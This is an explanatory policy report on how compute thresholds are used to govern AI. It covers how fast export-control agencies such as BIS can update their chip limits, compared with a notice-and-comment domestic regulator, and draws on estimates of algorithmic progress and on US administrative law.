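# How fast export-control agencies and notice-and-comment regulators can update AI compute rules

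## What are compute thresholds, and who sets them?

A compute threshold is a numerical limit on computing power that determines whether a legal rule applies. In AI, "compute" means the calculations that computer chips perform. AI systems need large amounts of it to learn from data (training) and to answer users, and governments have begun to write these thresholds into law. In the United States, a company may need an export licence to ship a chip above a certain speed. In California, a developer takes on safety duties once it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

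These thresholds become outdated as chips get faster and better algorithms get more out of each operation. How long it takes to update them depends a good deal on who has the authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with possible military uses, can rewrite its limits without asking the public first. A domestic AI safety regulator, if Congress created one, would by default have to publish a draft, take and answer comments, and be ready to defend the final rule in court.

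### Why governments count operations

Governments would like to regulate dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. But as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. By then the model may already have caused harm or been stolen. Developers can work out the compute for a large training run in advance, because they have to plan how many chips it will use and for how long. A regulator can therefore ask for that figure, and for a risk assessment, before the run begins.

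Training compute is also a rough guide to a model's capability. Bigger training runs have fairly reliably produced more capable models, and by Belfield's numbers GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. A high threshold also puts very little burden on everyone below it. Belfield thinks regulators could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies and leave universities and start-ups alone.

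All of this depends on the link between operations and ability, which can change. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to provide a way to change the number and, if necessary, to replace the measure.

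### Chips, data centres and training runs

The smallest thing a threshold can measure is a single chip. BIS's unit for that is total processing performance, or TPP: the operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Written out, the formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate is the basic step in a neural network's arithmetic: the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. BIS counts that as two operations, hence the 2. The technical note behind the unit, which Gomsa (2026) reprints, gives the case of a chip with 150 MacTOPS at 16 bits. Such a chip performs 300 trillion operations per second, and 300 × 16 makes a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100, for years a standard chip for training AI, peaks at about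 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

The formula includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives nearly the same result for both. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Under the same note, TPP is based on the chip's speed on dense matrices, where it processes every entry, not its higher speed on sparse matrices, where it skips zeros.

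The choice between dense and sparse counts can decide how an export application is reviewed. In January 2026, BIS set a threshold for exports to China at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. According to the law firm Pillsbury, chips below it moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their memory bandwidth was also below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H100 is well under 21,000 on the dense count but would score over 31,000 on the sparse count, which uses about double the speed.

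A limit on single chips does not stop a buyer from ordering many slightly slower ones. To address this, a regulator can limit aggregate TPP, the total TPP of all the chips in a data centre or a series of shipments. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. The January 2026 rule uses aggregate TPP to set a quota on shipments. According to Mayer Brown (2026), an exporter must certify that the aggregate TPP shipped to China and Macau is less than half of that shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The explanatory text in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, refers instead to shipments of "the product". For any one model of chip, the two ways of counting give the same result.

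S.5616, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, used a simpler measure and covered data centres with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, or an aggregate TPP of 1.6 billion at 16 bits.

A training-compute threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train one model, regardless of how fast the hardware is. A developer can estimate this total by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that peak they actually reach, and the length of the run in seconds. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days, while 10,000 would need nearly ten months. A modest data centre can therefore cross a training threshold if it trains one model for long enough, and a huge one can stay below it by training many smaller models.

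California's threshold is of this kind. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under 10^26 by splitting the work into stages. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

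### The rule-maker that exists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets its limits through its power over exports. A company needs a licence to send a controlled chip abroad, and the threshold determines which chips are controlled. In November 2026, BIS extended its controls to computing power that foreign customers use remotely. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China.

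That rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to change the term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that he also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. For now, only the wording has changed, and a footnote in the BIS rule explains that SI means AI.

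The November rule is an interim final rule, a type easiest to understand by comparison with the ordinary procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default steps for how federal agencies make rules and how people challenge them in court. An agency first publishes a proposed rule, which is not binding, and invites comments from anyone. It then responds to the significant comments and publishes a final rule, which has the force of law and ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days later. This sequence is called notice-and-comment rulemaking.

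An interim final rule binds people before the agency takes comments, which may or may not lead it to change anything. BIS's November rule took effect on the day of publication and left 60 days for comments. BIS can do this because federal law exempts export controls from the ordinary rulemaking steps, as matters that touch foreign affairs. It can also issue a final rule without proposing one first, so a BIS rule can be called "final" even if nobody outside government had a say in it.

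In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended its controls beyond hardware to the weights of closed AI models (the learned numbers that make up a model, which its developer keeps private), as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic. LawAI, which studies the law of AI, took no position on whether the decision was wise but objected to the means. It said the government was caught by surprise, improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. It recommended legislation. For now, export controls do some of what a safety regulator would do, because they are powers the government already has.

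### The rule-maker that is only proposed

No federal agency is responsible for setting a domestic training-compute threshold for safety. Anthropic has been one of the more vocal advocates for something like one. According to Quartz (2026), it called on Congress in June 2026 to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies above certain levels of revenue or research spending, and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. That same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed concern about how slowly political institutions move, comparing them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

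In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, an issue of his technology newsletter, government agencies or third parties they license would test frontier models, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release, under a defined administrative process.

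Amodei has moved away from compute on the last of the five elements. In September he suggested two methods: limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, and blocking models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards. He now prefers blocking, with a qualified agency in charge. According to Parekh's summary, he prefers it because it rewards developers for making models safer, while a compute cap only slows them down.

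That is a good argument against using compute as the main constraint, but a weaker one against using it to decide which models to test. An agency that tests for capabilities still has to make that choice before anyone knows what the models can do, and Anthropic's own June framework used a threshold of 10^25 operations for it.

Several bills have proposed which agency would oversee frontier AI. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing body within the Commerce Department, and would have established it in statute, according to Washington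 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest of any bill to creating a regulator with power over thresholds. The bill, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, defines a frontier model by the familiar 10^26 operations and creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules. All of those rules must follow section 553 of title 5, the APA's notice-and-comment provision. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority".

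The Under Secretary would have narrow authority over the compute threshold and could only raise it. The Under Secretary would review it at least every two years, considering advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training and other factors. The threshold is meant to cover only models that present catastrophic risk, roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication in final form.

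The one-way rule makes sense if the worry is that ordinary models will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. But if better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to pass another law. The bill's emergency power has the same gap. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but a model below the threshold is not a frontier model.

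It is also unclear how much of a regulator this would be. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the office appears in a single line of the definitions, with no budget and no special hiring powers. The earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years. The office would have 180 days from enactment to write its first three sets of rules.

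The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to take up AI legislation, though possibly with a cold response from the White House.

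The comparison with BIS therefore uses a hypothetical AI safety regulator, an agency or an office inside a department that Congress creates by statute to oversee frontier AI development and that may revise a training-compute threshold by rule. It would regulate domestic companies, so it could not count on the foreign-affairs exemption. Unless Congress provided otherwise, the APA would apply in full, with public comment before a rule and ordinary court review after it. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary fits this description, apart from the ban on lowering the threshold, and would work in the same department as BIS but under a different law.

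## How quickly does a compute threshold go out of date?

Each year, developers need several times less compute to train a model of a given ability, and they put about five times more compute into their largest training runs. A fixed training-compute threshold therefore starts to miss dangerous models and cover ordinary ones. How fast this happens depends on a few growth rates, and researchers disagree most about how quickly algorithms improve.

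### Better algorithms and data

Researchers measure an improvement in algorithms by the compute it saves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the "compute-equivalent gain" of a new method as the number of operations the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number the new one needs. If a model that used to take 3 × 10^25 operations now takes 10^25, the gain is 3. People usually call the yearly gain algorithmic progress, though it includes the effect of better training data.

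Many estimates put algorithmic progress at about a factor of 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, cites three of them. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei guessed a factor of 4 a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrived at a factor of 3. *The Price of Progress* starts with the yearly fall in the price of getting a given benchmark result from open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. Since this measures the cost of running models, its agreement with the training figures may be partly luck. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year for training.

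Newer estimates tend to be higher. One difficulty is that AI models soon reach top marks on any one benchmark, which leaves nothing to measure over longer periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then compared the training compute of equally capable models from different dates. Their main estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 6 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*,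 a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, adds that the intervals for different families of models ran from 2 to 50, and that two other methods in their paper gave 10 and 20.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to dangerous AI development. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The weighted average of the slopes is 60× per year, and the median is 16×. The author chose the weights by judgment, and each line rests on few models. Ho warns that fits of this kind can produce absurd results, in one case 30,000-fold progress in a year.

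Ho is hardly more confident in his own best guess, a factor of 10 a year with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret. The statistical models also tend to rest on the assumption that every lab's methods are equally good at any given moment, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate in one of Ho's earlier papers.

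Researchers also disagree about whether a single yearly rate makes sense. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared two kinds of language model trained at different scales: the older LSTM, which processes text one word at a time, and the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with the amount of compute used. Extended to 10^23 operations, the pattern implies that efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.2 a year, with nearly all of the gain coming from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

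If that is right, small developers have gained much less than the headline rates suggest. At 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power every two years. It would then take longer for developers to be able to train dangerous models below a fixed threshold. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the legal thresholds are at least ten million times higher. The experiments also left out post-training, the stages that follow a model's main training run, and relied on earlier literature for the effect of better data. A factor of 3 a year is a reasonable working figure, with 2 as the low case and 10 as the high case.

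### Chips and clusters

Hardware progress is slower and easier to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. The figure tracks what the average dollar of chip spending bought each quarter, after inflation. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of 30 per cent a year.

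As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10^26 operations, though what a developer can do with that much compute stays the same. At 49 per cent annual growth in performance per dollar, the chips for a given training run cost a third less after one year and about 80 per cent less after four. A limit on the performance of single chips goes out of date more directly, because each new generation exceeds it by more. A designer can also build a chip to fit just under the limit.

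Most of the growth in training compute comes from developers buying more chips and using them for longer. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. The largest data centre's computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, which fits a trend through ten past observations. The largest now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If all of it trained one model at 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would pass 10^26 operations in about two days.

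Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers will probably reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so the fivefold trend could then slow unless developers add chips faster.

### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

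The rates for algorithms mostly describe pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now put much more effort into post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. As a result, a better model can come from a smaller training run. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's imprecise estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which would put both models below California's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to a larger run, so the drop may have been temporary.

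Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. According to Ho's review, the early ones brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Nobody has a good estimate of the yearly efficiency gain from post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it.

Developers and users can also make a model more capable when they run it, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Training thresholds do not count the operations used to run a model, which are called inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses inference heavily. These figures are illustrative, but the hardware for heavy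 inference is spreading quickly. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole, according to a November 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can save even more compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so part of the saving comes from how the compute is counted. Distillation helps other developers catch up with the best models using little compute, though it does not by itself improve the best models. This matters a great deal for a safety threshold, because a regulator worried about help with biological weapons has to care about later models that can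 give it as well as the first, and so about catch-up rates like the one MIRI estimates.

### Too high and too low

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example of a threshold that becomes too high. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. An inspector who watched only the larger clusters would miss it. Capabilities also spread fast in practice. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That comparison does not cover training compute, but it gives an idea of how long a regulator has between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its arrival in a model anyone can download.

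A compute threshold can become too low in under two years. President Biden set one at 10^26 operations in an October 2023 executive order (since revoked), when no known model had reached it. The first model that Epoch AI knows of to reach it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, about 16 months later.

Counts of the models above each threshold are uncertain because many rely on estimates. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26, had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI calculates compute from the size of the model and its data, or from the chips and the training time, when the developer has disclosed them. Otherwise it often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of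 2.2 on average. The true number was probably higher even then, and it will have grown a lot since.

The best available figure for now is a projection from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It extrapolates trends in investment, hardware and the number of models released to estimate that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 give 10 and 80. These counts exclude models that are neither influential nor close to the state of the art, which regulators would least want to spend time on. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

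Belfield's case for thresholds relied on their affecting only five to ten of the largest companies. That number might hold for a while, but the regulator's workload would still grow because a few companies can train many models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would reduce the number of models covered, but it would also exempt every efficient model between 10^25 and 10^26, including any that can do what only a 10^26 model could do before. Changing the threshold cannot solve both problems, but a regulator that can change it often can at least choose whether to cover too many models or miss some capable ones.

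### What a delay costs

The update lag is the time from public evidence that a threshold no longer fits its purpose to the date a revised one takes effect. Its cost is easy to work out if algorithmic progress is steady. Let a be the factor by which efficiency grows each year and d the lag in years. A model trained right at the threshold after d years is then worth

a^d × the threshold

in operations of the original kind. Researchers call this effective compute. The table gives a^d for the working figure of 3 and for the low and high cases.

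| Lag | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Six months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| One year | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Two years | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| Four years | 16 | 81 | 10,000 |

With a = 3, after four years a developer using just under 10^26 operations can train a model that would originally have taken 8.1 × 10^27. The developer could also match a model that originally took 10^26 operations using only 1.2 × 10^24, which a thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about five weeks to perform.

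The dispute over the value of a hardly matters to an agency that can act within a month, because the drift in that time is between 6 and 21 per cent. After four years, the drift in the high case is more than 600 times that in the low case. A slow agency therefore has to forecast algorithmic progress years ahead, which the specialists cannot do, while a fast one can wait to see how much progress occurs. To keep the drift below a factor of two, an agency would have to bring a new threshold into effect every 12 months in the low case, every seven or eight months with a = 3, and every three or four months in the high case.

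Real progress is less smooth than the formula. The tenfold gain from reasoning models on some benchmarks came in a burst, and if an agency had been halfway through a rulemaking at the time, its threshold would have become far more outdated than the table suggests. But if savings do depend on scale, the formula overstates what small developers can do.

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold set at ten times the size of the current largest run lasts about 17 months before a run passes it. The FRONTIER Act has two-year reviews and a 180-day wait, so frontier runs could grow more than fiftyfold before a new threshold took effect, if that trend held.

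### A data centre at the limit

Under BIS's November rule on remote access, for example, the "significant volume" that triggers a licence is anything above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres count together if their operators have linked them to work as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a training run between several sites.

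At 16 bits, a limit of 12,000,000 allows 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, these chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A run of 10^25 operations would therefore take about a year, and one of 10^26 about ten and a half years. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible training run at nine months, in which a customer just under the limit could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the limit is fairly strict by today's standards. Training with 8-bit numbers would double these speeds.

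If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, these times will shrink. With a = 3, the customer could match today's 10^25 run in about four months a year from now, and in six weeks a year after that. Matching today's 10^26 run takes about a decade now, but would take about seven weeks in four years' time. In the low case it would still take eight months. In the high case it would take nine hours, which probably shows that the high rate shouldn't be extrapolated over four years.

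The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wants the rule to keep these companies from running advanced models, and a fixed limit becomes looser over time for this purpose too. If *The Price of Progress* is right about inference, the amount of useful work the same 760 chips can do roughly triples each year. MIRI raised both problems with BIS. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) listed algorithmic progress, and the difference between pre-training and other uses of compute, among the things BIS should consider when it updates its rules.

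### The case against counting operations

Some critics think faster updates would not help much, because compute is a poor proxy for danger at any threshold. Ansari's *Beyond Training* describes computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Much depends on how people use a model after training. The paper also lists four ways, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use a lot of compute for inference.

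A better definition can close some of these gaps. California already counts the compute used for later fine-tuning toward the original run's total. Inference compute is much harder to include, because it is used after training and often on someone else's computers. If models continue to get more of their abilities from inference, a regulator could revise its training threshold every month and still miss the models it is meant to cover.

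The usual reply is that a threshold only has to pick out which models to test, as in Anthropic's June framework. Ansari accepts thresholds as a pre-screen of this kind and wants separate rules for inference. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call compute a pragmatic though indirect proxy for risk. They point out that tests of dangerous abilities cannot detect a kind of failure that nobody has thought to test for. They want regulators to adjust the threshold when tests show that a model has reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, and to have the power to do so quickly.

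This is a good defence of using a threshold to decide which models to test. A threshold that is too low means the regulator examines some harmless models and their developers lose a little time, whereas one that is too high means nobody examines a dangerous model. A safety regulator can therefore set its threshold low and rely on the tests to identify the dangerous models, as long as it has enough staff to test all the models the threshold covers.

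The defence works less well for export controls, because BIS does not use its chip limits to decide which models to examine. A chip below the limit can ship with no later test to catch a mistake, and a new rule cannot easily bring it back from abroad. But BIS is trying to restrict computing power itself, so it has less need of a proxy. Hooker's objection therefore matters less to BIS than how much computing its limits allow a buyer to do each year.

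## Why can export-control agencies make rules without prior comment?

BIS can skip prior comment because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind its export controls, exempts them from most of the APA, including the comment requirement and ordinary court review. This protection is separate from, and stronger than, the APA's own exemption for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, which people often credit instead. Any agency can use that exemption to skip notice and comment, but opponents can still ask a court whether the rule really involves such a function.

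### The foreign-affairs exemption

The foreign affairs exemption is as old as the APA, and courts still disagree about its scope. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) quotes the committee reports, in which Congress warned against applying the exemption to a matter merely because it extends beyond the country's borders. The committees had in mind matters where public rulemaking would "clearly provoke definitely undesirable international consequences". But the drafters also replaced "diplomatic function" with the broader "foreign affairs function", so they meant to cover more than diplomacy.

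Defenders of the exemption argue that agencies need speed and secrecy. Notice and comment can take months or years, and the agency has to give its reasons in public, which is awkward if they come from intelligence. Migala (2024), in *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception*, cites financial sanctions, whose targets could move their money if the Treasury announced its plans first. He also cites the 2022 export limits on Russia. Those limits amended BIS's own regulations, so ECRA's exclusion would have been enough, which shows that even specialists mix up that exclusion and the foreign affairs exception.

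To decide whether the foreign-affairs exemption applies, some courts ask whether public comment would have had undesirable international consequences. Others ask whether the rule clearly and directly involves foreign affairs, and a few combine the tests or ignore both. Migala, a State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thinks both tests stray from the statute and that courts should accept the exemption's traditional uses. For now, an agency that relies on the exemption takes some risk that a judge will throw out its rule.

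In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025). Trade lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected courts to decide for themselves whether that is correct. Even if judges accept the determination, it covers only what crosses a border, so it would not exempt a domestic AI safety regulator from notice and comment.

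In Recommendation 73-5, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, proposed abolishing the exemption because it considered exempting a whole category of rules neither necessary nor desirable. It would have kept an exemption only for matters that an executive order requires officials to keep secret. To skip prior comment on other rules, agencies would rely on good cause, the APA's general exception for cases where comment is impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. They could also declare in advance that certain narrow classes of rule met that standard. In the study behind the proposal, *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA*, Bonfield (1972) accepted that procedure should not restrict the government's freedom to act, but argued that the public's interest in early involvement deserved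 real weight.

Congress never made the change. It would have made little difference to export controls anyway, because they had a separate exclusion.

### The exclusion for export controls

That exclusion is now in section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Apart from two enforcement exceptions, it exempts everything officials do under ECRA's export-control provisions from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5. Section 553 contains the notice-and-comment steps, and sections 701 to 706 give people the right to challenge agency action in court. The exclusion doesn't cover section 552, so BIS still has to publish its rules.

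This exclusion covers any rule BIS issues under ECRA, so BIS does not have to show that the rule affects relations with another government or that comment would do harm. The State Department, which controls weapons exports, has to rely on the weaker protection for foreign affairs functions. *Exclusion of functions from the Administrative Procedure Act*, a section of its regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats arms export control as one of those functions.

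The exclusion depends on the statute, so BIS loses it when it acts under a different one. A former official told Export Compliance Daily that BIS's rules against certain Chinese connected vehicles, which were issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, have no such exemption. The same problem used to arise whenever the main export statute lapsed and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers. During one such lapse in the 1980s, a federal court agreed to review a licence denial that the statute would have shielded from review, according to a document held by the Reagan Library. ECRA has no expiry date, so BIS no longer faces this problem.

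Congress first excluded export controls from the APA in the *Export Control Act of 1949*, less than three years after the APA became law. The Act does not explain the exclusion, but its purposes suggest a reason. Congress wanted to stop foreign buyers from draining scarce materials from the country and to monitor exports that might matter to national security. If the government had announced a limit on a scarce material weeks in advance, traders would have had a strong reason to ship as much as possible before it took effect. The Justice Department had made the same argument about financial controls in its 1947 manual, and the argument applies equally well to AI chips.

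The next major statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, kept the exclusion but encouraged public comment. Section 13(b), as codified in the U.S. Code, declared Congress's intent that officials propose new export controls and take comments before the controls took effect, "to the extent practicable". If a control had to take effect immediately, Congress wanted officials to take comments afterwards and reissue the rule after considering them.

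ECRA's section on procedure has no such passage. It instead requires notice to two congressional committees. ECRA also makes it national policy to have an efficient process for updating controls regularly and enough flexibility to deal with new threats. Since 2018, BIS has therefore had a clearer instruction to keep its limits current and less pressure to seek public comment first.

### From a letter to a proposed rule

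BIS has five main ways to impose or explain a control. The table lists them roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Instrument | Who must agree | When it binds | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Commerce, which must consult State, Defense and Energy on the process | On receipt | The company that receives it |
| Published guidance | BIS | It has no force of its own | Nobody directly, though exporters rely on it |
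| Interim final rule | Commerce, after consulting State, Defense and Energy; the White House reviews significant rules | On publication, or on a later date given in the rule | Everyone who deals in the controlled items |
| Temporary 0Y521 classification | Commerce, with the agreement of State and Defense | On publication, for a year at first | Everyone who exports the item, except to Canada |
| Proposed rule | As for an interim final rule | Only after BIS issues a final version | Nobody until then, and afterwards everyone it covers |

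An "is informed" letter is a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. Commerce can send one because ECRA allows it to inform people of a licence requirement "individually by specific notice" (U.S. Code, 2021). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours.

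A letter can work faster than any published rule, but it does not bind the recipient's competitors. If several companies sell similar chips, BIS has to write to each of them or follow the letter with a rule. BIS does not have to publish the letter, so other companies may not know what the limit is.

Published guidance tells exporters how BIS interprets existing rules. BIS can both issue and abandon it quickly. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreign customer use cloud software remotely is not an export, as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies widely relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when the June letter treated remote access to a model as an export.

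BIS could use guidance to explain how to count a chip's operations, but it would need a rule to change the limit for everyone. The ability to issue guidance gives BIS little advantage over other agencies, because the APA lets any agency issue interpretations and general statements of policy without prior comment.

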